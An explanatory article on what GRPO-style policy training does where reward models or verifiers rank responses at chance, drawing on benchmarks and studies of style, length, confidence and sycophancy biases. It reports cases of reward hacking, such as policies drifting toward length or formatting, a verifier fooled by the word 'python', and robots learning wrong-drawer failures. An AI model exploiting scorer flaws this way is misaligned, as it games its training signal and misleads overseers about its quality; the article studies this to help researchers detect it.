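# What policy optimization does where the reward model is effectively guessing

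## How a policy is trained on a score, and what guessing means

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to further train a language model after its initial training on text. The model writes responses to prompts, a separate system scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The scorer can be a reward model (a second neural network that returns a number), a verifier (a program or model that marks a response right or wrong), or a general language model used as a judge.

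A scorer's mistakes can cluster. A reward model, for example, may rank answers to everyday questions well but rank answers to specialist questions no better than chance. A guessed region is a set of prompts or responses where the scorer does no better than chance at ranking good responses above bad ones. Training continues there as it does elsewhere, because the algorithm still receives a score and nothing marks that score as a guess. The effect on the policy depends on how the score is produced and how the update uses it.

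### Where the score comes from

Reward models learn from comparisons. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns these choices into scores. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and sets the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

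A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

To build the reward model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with a linear layer that returns one number, and minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter model, batches of 256, and a single pass over human preference data, which worked better than longer schedules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that each pair's gradient is weighted by 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is r(chosen) − r(rejected), so the pairs that the model scores nearly equal or in the wrong order have the most influence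 on training.

Under this formula, if annotators split evenly on some kind of pair, the expected loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores is zero, so the reward model should learn to score both responses alike. This holds only where the dataset contains such pairs. On inputs unlike anything in the dataset, the network still returns a score, which depends on whatever features helped it on other pairs.

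A verifier returns 1 for accept and 0 for reject. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), distinguishes three families of verifiers. An answer checker extracts the final answer from the response and matches it against a key. An execution-based checker runs what the policy wrote, for instance a program on unit tests. A model-based verifier is a language model that reads the response and compares it with a reference. Each family fails in its own ways. For example, a string matcher may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and a test suite that covers too little may pass a broken program.

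The true reward is the score a perfect scorer would give. It is normally unavailable during training, so researchers who want to track it have to build tasks where they can compute it.

### One training step

Much current training uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break its loop into four steps. The policy writes a group of G responses to one prompt. The scorer gives response i a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then standardizes the rewards within the group to get each response's advantage,

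Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

and finally it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x).

Here η is the learning rate and π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives response yᵢ. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes yᵢ more likely. The advantage determines whether the update moves along that direction or against it, and how far.

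If a verifier accepts one of four responses, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If the verifier accepts all four, every deviation from the mean is zero and the group produces no update. The calculation doesn't use the true reward, so the update would push the policy towards the accepted response just as strongly if that response were wrong.

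GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the opening phrase, the headings and the number of sentences get as much credit as the step that solved the problem. With an accurate scorer, the credit for these stylistic features averages out over many samples, because good and bad responses share most of them. Where the score does not depend on quality, training may reinforce little besides style.

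Two devices limit the updates. The first is clipping, which matters when the algorithm takes several gradient steps on one batch of responses. It uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the batch. The token's gradient becomes zero if the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1 + ε, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1 − ε. With ε at 0.2, a token that started at 50% stops receiving upward pushes from that batch at 60%. The limit resets with each batch, so it does not bound how far the policy moves over a whole run. Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step, when the ratio is exactly 1, so it had no effect in *DeepSeekMath*'s own run, which made a single update per batch.

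The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference policy over the course of training. It subtracts β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies from the objective. The reference is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and β = 0.04. Many later verifier-based recipes drop the penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The penalty matters where the reward model is guessing because it is the only term in the objective that pulls the policy back toward its starting point regardless of the scores.

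A scorer can also steer outputs without training the policy. In best-of-n, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Because the policy's parameters don't change, best-of-n is a convenient way to see what a scorer selects for.

### What an accuracy figure covers

The usual measure of a reward model is ranking accuracy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define it for a given prompt and distribution of response pairs as the share of pairs for which the reward model's score difference has the same sign as the true difference. Chance level is one half. Because only the sign counts, a reward model that scores good responses slightly above bad ones can have the same accuracy as one that scores them far above.

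For verifiers, the counterpart of ranking accuracy is Youden's J, the rate of accepting correct responses minus the rate of accepting wrong ones. A perfect verifier has J = 1. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 90% of wrong ones has J = 0, and so does one that accepts 10% of each. A negative J means that the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones. If a verifier independently marks one randomly drawn correct response and one randomly drawn wrong one, and a tie counts as half right, its expected ranking accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so J = 0 corresponds to an accuracy of one half.

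A high average accuracy can hide the prompts on which a reward model is guessing. Suppose it ranks 95% of pairs correctly on nine tenths of the prompts and 50% on the remaining tenth. Its overall accuracy is still 90.5%. The problem can be more extreme with verifiers. If a policy solves only 5% of a hard set of problems, a verifier that rejects every answer is 95% accurate on that set, with J = 0. Agreement figures for judges are similarly inflated. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) calculate that 85% raw agreement with human labels on one popular chat benchmark is only about 0.48 on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1.

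Benchmarks also test the scorer on their own prompts and on responses from other models, whereas training applies it to the training prompts and to whatever the current policy writes. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead when these two sets of data differ substantially.

### Regions of prompts and regions of responses

A guessed region can be a set of prompts. For example, the reward model may be at chance on every pair of answers to a certain class of legal question. The training set determines how often such prompts come up, so the policy can't avoid them, but developers can leave them out. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, left instruction-following and agentic prompts out of its final stage because its reward model could not reliably assess complex constraints. It also rejected a more diverse prompt set on which reward rose slowly while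 scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

If the reward model overrates all responses to a prompt by the same amount, GRPO removes the excess when it subtracts the group mean, so the error does no harm. Only errors that differ between responses to the same prompt affect the policy.

A reward model may also guess on certain kinds of responses. It may rank ordinary answers well but be unreliable on answers of 3,000 words, or on answers written mostly as code. The policy determines how often such responses come up. At the start it may almost never write them, so the errors matter little. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified class of policies that wrong rewards on improbable responses have a negligible effect, because a response influences the update in proportion to its probability. This guarantee weakens as training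 continues, because the largest initial probability the bound allows shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

In such a region, the scorer ranks good responses against bad ones at chance. Training moves the policy into the region if responses there score higher on average than responses outside it. Accuracy measured only on pairs from within the region doesn't show how their scores compare with those outside.

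### Three scorers with the same accuracy

Reward models can score the same responses differently and still all have an accuracy of one half. For example, suppose a prompt comes from a guessed region and the policy gives equal probability to four responses: a short good one, a long good one, a short bad one and a long bad one. Length is therefore unrelated to quality. We can score these responses in three ways, each giving every response a 0 or a 1.

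The coin scorer flips a fair coin every time it receives a response, even one it has scored before. The arbitrary scorer flipped a coin once for each response and reuses the results; on this prompt, it accepts the short good response and the long bad one. The length scorer accepts the two long responses. A fourth, flat scorer gives every response the same score.

All four have J = 0, because each accepts good and bad responses at the same rate. All four also have a ranking accuracy of one half if a tie counts as half right. The length scorer, for instance, gets the long good response against the short bad one right, gets the short good response against the long bad one wrong, and ties on the other two pairs. The advantages that reach the policy look quite different, here for a large group:

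| Response | Coin scorer | Arbitrary scorer | Length scorer | Flat scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, good | +1 or −1, average 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Long, good | +1 or −1, average 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Short, bad | +1 or −1, average 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Long, bad | +1 or −1, average 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

In every column, the two good responses have the same average advantage as the two bad ones, so none of the scorers pushes the policy towards or away from quality, at least at first. *Reward Blindness* (2026), a study of models that translate questions into database queries, proves this in general. If the average reward is the same with and without some error, the expected update has no component aimed at that error. The error's frequency can then change only through sampling noise or through correlation with features that do affect the reward.

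Those two exceptions distinguish the columns. The coin scorer's scores don't correlate with any feature of the responses, so only sampling noise remains, and each update is as likely to be undone by the next as extended. The length scorer pushes the policy in the same direction on every prompt, so the updates add up, and the policy can raise its score just by changing the length of its responses. The arbitrary scorer is also consistent, but only within each prompt. On the next prompt it may accept the two short responses or both bad ones, so to score well the policy has to memorize what was accepted on each prompt, which takes repeated exposure to the same prompts.

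Best-of-n shows the same contrast without any training. With a coin scorer, it returns a random one of the n responses, which is equivalent to a single draw. With a length scorer that returns the actual word count, it returns the longest of the n.

A verifier that accepts everything produces no update, but a reward model rarely returns exactly equal scores. It may give four responses 0.5001, 0.5003, 0.4999 and 0.5001, with differences that mean nothing. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0, as large as those from clearly separated scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes this effect for Bradley-Terry reward models and reports that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the responses. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives that when the rewards contain noise, the lower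 bound on the squared error of a prompt's gradient estimate grows as one over the reward variance on that prompt.

Without the division, near-equal scores can leave a policy almost unchanged, whereas with it they can produce full-strength updates. For the undivided case, Razin and colleagues prove that when a reward model barely separates the responses a policy is likely to write, the gradient almost vanishes and training is very slow, even if the ranking is perfect.

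### Fresh noise and repeatable error

The coin scorer makes fresh noise, an error that is new each time, so the policy cannot learn to cause it. The arbitrary scorer and the length scorer make repeatable errors, which recur with the same prompt and response or the same feature. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for verifiers. It calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the prompt or on anything else about the response. The rates of false acceptance and false rejection stay constant during training if the errors are random. They can change if the errors are systematic, because the policy may learn to trigger or avoid them, so a J measured before training may no longer hold later.

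Most reward models give repeatable scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that a trained neural reward model computes its score in a single forward pass. With fixed parameters, the same input gives the same output. Even where the model's ranking is pure guesswork, its score is a fixed function of the text. That function may be arbitrary, or it may depend on something as simple as length, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

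Judges that sample their verdicts add new random noise each time they run. A language model picks each word at random from a distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues summarize found that judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a set of chat answers gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

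A judge's error usually has a random part and a recurring part, and averaging reduces only the random part. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score student essays at least three times each. Averaging two scores made a judge's result stable but did not bring it up to human-level accuracy, because the recurring error remained. Similarly, Norman and colleagues found that two of their judges were almost perfectly consistent across runs but still favored one of the two positions in which an answer could appear. With the more biased judge, answers in one position won about 69% of comparisons, although the researchers had shown every pair in both orders.

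Running a judge at temperature 0 is a common way to reduce the variance of its ratings. Where the judge is guessing, this replaces noise that varies between ratings with a repeatable error that the policy can learn. A judge that would accept a response 51% of the time when sampling will, roughly speaking, accept it every time at temperature 0, though its guess is no better than before.

A policy may behave in one of three ways in a guessed region. It may drift, with updates that have no consistent direction, as the equations of Rad and colleagues predict at J = 0. It may exploit style, moving steadily towards length, formatting or persuasive wording because the scores happen to track them, while the true reward stays about the same. Or it may collapse, with the true reward falling because the behavior that earns the score gets in the way of good answers. Egashira and colleagues saw such a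 collapse, with the true reward dropping to nearly zero, under a verifier that wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python".

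## Where reward models are near chance

Researchers find the regions where a reward model is guessing by measuring its accuracy separately for each kind of prompt or response. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) did this for writing style. Several later papers used the same benchmark, so scores from 2024 to 2026 are comparable.

### Style against substance

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts from chat, mathematics, code and safety. Each comes with a correct and an incorrect response, usually both written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the author's general writing style doesn't reveal which is correct. In one example, two sentences about Schrödinger's cat differ by only one word: the correct one has "superposition" and the incorrect one has "entanglement". One reward model gave the correct sentence 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47. Adding a clause to the end of the incorrect sentence raised its score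 to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the correct sentence a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the original incorrect one, and the longer incorrect sentence a 54.7% chance of being preferred to the shorter one.

Every response exists in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing the three correct versions with the three incorrect ones gives nine comparisons per prompt, which form a three-by-three matrix. The Normal score is accuracy on the diagonal, where both responses have the same style. The Easy score is accuracy on the three cells where the correct response has the richer style, and the Hard score is accuracy on the three where the incorrect response does. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three scores. One that always scored the richer style higher, like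 the length scorer in the previous section, would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its Hard score was below the 50% expected by chance, but seven of the top 20 models scored above 50% on Hard. The highest of these scored 69.4% on Hard and only 57.5% on Easy, so it tended to score plainer responses higher.

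In mathematics and code, the leading model's Hard scores were 28.4% and 30.7%, well below chance. When the incorrect answer had the richer style, the model ranked it first about seven times in ten. In training, that would be worse than guessing because the error is consistent.

### Scores since 2024

Reward models can now score well on the Hard split. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that scores 93.5% on it and 96.0% on average. Its developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, then added pairs from the rest with the labels swapped. When trained on the 26 million pairs alone, the model scored 86.5% on Hard. Trained on the same pairs, a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored only 54.8%, and an 8-billion-parameter model from a different family scored 70.1%.

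Reward models trained on less data still fail. Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, trained models on about 40,000 pairs. Their Hard scores were between 21% and 44%, while most of their Easy scores were above 90%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a standard public dataset, and it scored 42.4%.

| Reward model | Source | Easy | Normal | Hard |
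|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Liu and colleagues | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| V2, 8B, with swapped pairs | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| V2, 0.6B | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, standard data | Wang and colleagues | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 40,000 pairs | Miao and colleagues | 92.2 | 66.0 | 21.1 |

Reward models that write out their reasons before choosing have not closed the gap either. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 76.1% for such a model and calls it the state of the art, though the best Skywork model scores 20 points higher. Seven earlier models of this type listed in the paper score between 55% and 67% on code.

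Even the strongest Skywork model is weak on some kinds of prompts. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the model must pick the best of several responses, it chooses correctly 97.3% of the time on safety prompts but 67.8% on prompts with precise instructions. Reward models are also weak at judging preferences about style. *RMGAP* (2026) tests this with responses that differ only in style, and the best of 24 reward models ranked 69.97% of the pairs correctly. On reasoning prompts, the best model that outputs a plain score reached 65.85%.

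### Features that move the score

In RM-Bench, style means length and formatting. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked at a wider set of features in five reward models, three of them from the Skywork V2 family.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school mathematics problems and compared an incorrect answer with a correct answer of similar length, then with a correct answer of about 477 words, more than twice as long. An older reward model was at chance on the first comparison but usually chose the correct answer on the second, because it rewarded length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

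Reward models give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. All five models favored a confident version of a wrong answer over a less confident version of the same answer.

Moving the correct option to a different place in a multiple-choice question also changed the results, by 2% to 28% depending on the model.

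The sycophancy test took questions that a reward model had answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases. The Skywork model that scored 86.5% on the Hard split did so in 31% of cases, so its robustness to formatting didn't carry over to sycophancy.

The last feature was how closely a response matched a particular language model's way of writing. For each of ten language models, the researchers computed how probable each response was under that model relative to the others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. Squared, these larger correlations correspond to 4–16% of the variation in how the responses rank.

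### Verifiers on hard problems and strong policies

A verifier's accuracy depends on both the problem and the model that wrote the response. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the answer key. On harder problems, the judges rejected more correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi cite the study as showing that judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest.

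Qwen2.5-72B accepted more wrong solutions when the solver was stronger. It rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every correct solution, its Youden's J on the stronger model's work would have been only 0.17, equivalent to a ranking accuracy of 58.5%. Weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models more often make one early error and then reason consistently from it.

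Using a better judge gives only limited help on hard problems. In mathematics, the average of the rates at which judges accepted correct solutions and rejected wrong ones leveled off around 0.65 as the judges improved. On hard natural-language reasoning problems, it fell below 0.5. These results compare different models, so they only suggest how a verifier would perform as a single policy improves during training.

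Giving the verifier a reference answer makes the task much easier, but accuracy can still be near chance on some types of answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests verifiers on 2,000 responses across four answer types, with half the responses of each type correct. A widely used rule-based checker was right on 85.6% of numerical answers, 55.0% of multiple-choice answers and 51.6% of free-text answers. Because half the free-text answers are correct, 51.6% accuracy corresponds to a J of just 0.03. GPT-4o scored above 90% on all four types.

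Yan and colleagues also built a harder set from responses on which five strong models split three to two. GPT-4o dropped from 93% to 73%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 83% to 55%. Llama-3.3-70B's drop is partly due to the selection, since it was one of the five models. The baseline also changes, because rejecting every response in this set would score 70.9%. That is barely below GPT-4o's 73%, although GPT-4o's J could still be well above zero. The best systems reached 87.9%.

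### A good average over a bad subset

A reward model can look accurate overall but be near chance on the failures that training makes more common. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this with reward models that score robots from camera images. The robot had to open the middle of several drawers. Some attempts failed completely, while others opened the wrong drawer. The reward model, Robometer, ranked a success above a failure 85.0% of the time, but only 53.9% of the time when the failure was opening the wrong drawer.

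The overall figure is a weighted average. If λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer, then

overall accuracy = λ · (accuracy against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) · (accuracy against other failures).

At the start, 17.2% of attempts succeeded and 14.1% opened the wrong drawer, so wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of failures (λ ≈ 0.17). Overall accuracy is therefore 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850, and most of it comes from easy negatives. In a second study with a different starting policy, overall accuracy was 81.3%, but accuracy against wrong-drawer failures was 37.2%.

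Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the true outcome raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Someone who checked only the reward model's overall accuracy and the policy's success rate would have missed the rise in wrong-drawer failures under Robometer.

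The explanation applies to text as well. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), up to a constant. If the penalty is strong, an outcome c changes at the rate

d log p(c) / d(1/β) = (mean reward of c) − (mean reward of all attempts).

Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. Successes therefore scored 0.32 above the overall average and wrong-drawer failures 0.29 above it, so both should become more common at nearly the same relative rate. Wrong-drawer failures only need to outscore the average attempt, not successes, to become more common.

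### Why a scorer ends up guessing

Sometimes the scorer lacks the information it needs. A verifier without an answer key tends to solve the problem itself and compare answers, so its judgment is only as good as its own solution. Zhou and colleagues found that in 39.1% of the cases where the verifier rejected a correct response to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake.

In other cases the information is available, but training did little to make the model use it. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It had learned to recognize the type of task but not to take into account which object the instruction named. The researchers recommend adding training examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

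Preference data may also contain a cue that is easier to learn than quality, such as length. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that annotators chose the longer response in 56–63% of pairs across open datasets. Where the reward model can't judge content and length is the only usable feature, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the score gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the fraction of pairs in which the longer response wins. The gap is 0.24 for 56% and 0.53 for 63%. Even with a gap this small, the reward model ranks the longer response first every time, though annotators only mildly favored it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can then enlarge the gap.

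Wang and colleagues tested whether the training data was the cause by giving some pairs more weight and others less. Without any new pairs, the Hard score rose by 14.2 points, to 56.6%, but the Easy score fell by 14.0 points and the Normal score fell from 70.6% to 69.1%. The reward model relied less on style, but it was no better at judging content when styles matched.

More data doesn't always help. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the initial model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat a previous leader with 70 billion parameters. Wrong labels are part of the problem. Swapping the labels on rejected pairs and training on them raised the Hard score from 86.5% to 93.5%, which would be hard to explain if most of the original labels had been right.

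Annotators can also disagree for good reasons. If 60% of them prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer short ones, a single score can match only one group's preference. The reward model will then rank the detailed answer first and be wrong for the other 40%, however much data its developers collect.

Finally, a reward model's accuracy in some region may fall to near chance during training because the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi mention a reward model for reasoning steps that lost accuracy as reinforcement learning progressed. They also point out that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses, and that no one has directly measured how often a changing policy produces exploitable errors.

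### How well accuracy predicts training

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy. They trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured what fraction of the achievable gain in true reward the policy obtained:

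The ratio is the change in true reward after training on the substitute, divided by the change in true reward after training on the true reward itself. Both changes are measured from the start of training.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm closely related to GRPO. Accuracy therefore helps predict the outcome, but reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies.

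The link between reward model accuracy and outcome is weaker within individual prompt categories. With best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics prompts. With PPO, this correlation was 0.145, and accuracy in every other category correlated more strongly with the mathematics outcome. The strongest correlation was for accuracy on safety prompts, at 0.313. Wen and colleagues suggest that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO. Best-of-n has no such interaction because it leaves the policy unchanged.

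Theory gives one idea of what accuracy ought to predict. Suppose the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Wen and colleagues give equations for the accuracy a and for the fraction d of a response's score advantage that is real, and these combine into

d = sin²(π(a − ½)).

The real share of the advantage is zero when the reward model is 50% accurate, about a tenth at 60%, a half at 75% and nine tenths at 90%. Some of the tested pairs of true and substitute rewards departed from this curve. Optimizing the substitutes hardly ever reduced the true reward when one model supplied it, but did so in nearly every case when another model did, at similar levels of accuracy. Independent noise can't explain the difference, but errors that depend on features of the response could.

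Reward model benchmarks may predict a policy's performance better if they test against misleading style. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between scores on their benchmark and the policy's performance on later tasks, compared with 0.21 for an earlier benchmark without style controls. However, they compared only four reward models, and the 0.55 correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

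The robot experiments suggest a more direct measure than ranking accuracy. In a simplified version of the drawer task, Luo and colleagues used the starting policy's attempts to calculate how accurately the reward model ranked successes above wrong-drawer failures, and how far the mean reward of those failures was from the overall mean. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.10 with the later change in wrong-drawer failures, while the difference in mean reward had a correlation of 0.80. A related rule, which compares wrong-object attempts with the attempts they would replace, gave the correct direction of change in all nine main studies, seven of them predicted in advance. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, the rule flagged a problem, and training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements it flagged none, and that share fell from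 18% to zero.

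## Random drift when the score is fresh noise

Fresh noise gives every response to a prompt the same average reward, so it favors none of them in the long run. The policy still changes because each update uses only a few scores, and those scores differ by chance.

### Why the average update is zero

With the coin scorer, the advantages depend only on the coins, and the text of the responses has no influence on them. When two quantities are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, so the average contribution of a response is

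E[A · ∇ log π(y)] = E[A] · E[∇ log π(y)].

The second factor is zero for any policy, because its probabilities always add up to 1:

E[∇ log π(y)] = Σ π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same identity to show that GRPO's expected update is a rescaled version of the ideal gradient. The identity also implies that a scorer that accepts responses at random gives an expected update of zero, even if it accepts 90% of them and the algorithm doesn't subtract a baseline.

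The average squared length of the update is not zero. Terms that pair two different responses cancel on average, but each response's own term remains:

E‖Δθ‖² = (η²/G) · E[A²] · E‖∇ log π(y)‖².

GRPO standardizes rewards, so E[A²] is close to 1 regardless of the scorer. When the scores are fresh noise, successive updates have no common direction, so the policy's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of updates. Four times as many updates move it about twice as far, whereas a consistent signal would move it up to four times as far.

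*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) splits a GRPO update into an expected part, an error from sampling only some of the possible responses, and an error from estimating advantages within a finite group. If the scorer flips a coin for each response, every response has an expected advantage of zero, so the first two parts are zero and the whole update comes from error in the estimated advantages.

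### Learning, neutrality and reversal

Rad and colleagues derive an equation that holds for the coin scorer and for better and worse scorers. They treat a prompt as a choice between good and bad answers and follow p, the probability that the policy gives a bad one. J is the verifier's acceptance rate for good answers minus its rate for bad ones, which is also the difference between their average rewards. Dividing J by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ(p), gives an advantage gap of J/σ(p).

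The gap lowers the log-odds of a bad answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), at a rate of η · p(1 − p) · J/σ(p). The factor p(1 − p) appears because the policy has to produce both kinds of answer for the scores to separate them. Converting log-odds back into a probability multiplies the rate by p(1 − p) again, which gives

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)².

Here σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. Every factor except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is positive, the probability of a bad answer falls toward 0. If J is negative, it rises toward 1. If J is zero, the probability stays at its starting value under this equation.

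The equation predicts that all verifiers with a positive J lead to the same end point but at different speeds, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". When good and bad answers are equally likely and the verifier makes both kinds of error equally often, a J of 0.5 halves the speed compared with a perfect verifier. The slowdown can be larger late in training. The probability of a bad answer shrinks as 1/t² with a perfect verifier, but only as 1/t if the verifier rejects some correct answers.

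The equation describes the average update, so at J = 0 it leaves out the only thing that moves the policy.

### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems with unit tests and 594 validation problems. They treated the test result as the truth and flipped it at chosen rates, drawing a new flip for each response instead of corrupting a problem's label once. They trained with GRPO, using groups of eight responses and no KL penalty. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates, or two passes through the training problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt.

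| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

At J = 0, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, about four of the 594 problems, so these runs show no systematic direction, as the equation predicts.

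Average accuracy doesn't show whether the policy changed. Suppose a policy answers each of 100 prompts correctly half the time, then drifts until it always gives the same answer to each. It would end up always right on about 50 prompts and always wrong on the rest, so its average accuracy would still be about 50%. Detecting the drift requires measuring accuracy on each prompt or comparing the answers that separate runs give to the same prompt. Each training problem came up only twice, which left little opportunity for drift on any one of them.

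At J = −0.1, accuracy moved in the predicted direction but much further than predicted. For a problem of average difficulty, the equation gives a speed less than a tenth of that with a perfect verifier. But accuracy fell by 12.6 points, while the perfect verifier raised it by 8.0. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing policy may have produced longer responses that exceeded the token limit. The training software gives such responses a reward of zero, which would add a systematic error to the random one and lower J further.

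In the two settings with J = 0.3, rejecting correct programs did less harm than accepting wrong ones. Rad and colleagues connect this with the 1/t and 1/t² rates, but those rates favor the verifier that never rejects a correct program, which did worse. The early part of the equation explains the order better. When the policy is mostly wrong, a verifier that accepts no wrong programs accepts very little, so σ(p) is small and the advantage gap is large.

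### Small groups and genetic drift

Biologists call a similar process genetic drift. In a small population, some individuals leave more offspring than others by luck, so a gene can become more or less common over generations even if it has no effect on survival. *Fitness Uniform Optimization*, a paper on evolutionary algorithms, notes that without enough mutation, a finite population eventually converges on a single genome even when there is no selection pressure.

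Rad and colleagues compare the G responses in a group to such a population. Random deviations from their equation shrink as 1/√G, so an infinitely large group would follow it exactly. The deviations also occur with a perfect verifier, but a consistent signal soon outweighs them in that case.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which turns even tiny score differences into full-sized advantages. Individual responses therefore get pushes of the same typical size whether or not the score is informative. Pushes from an informative score correlate with the answers, while pushes from a random score partly cancel.

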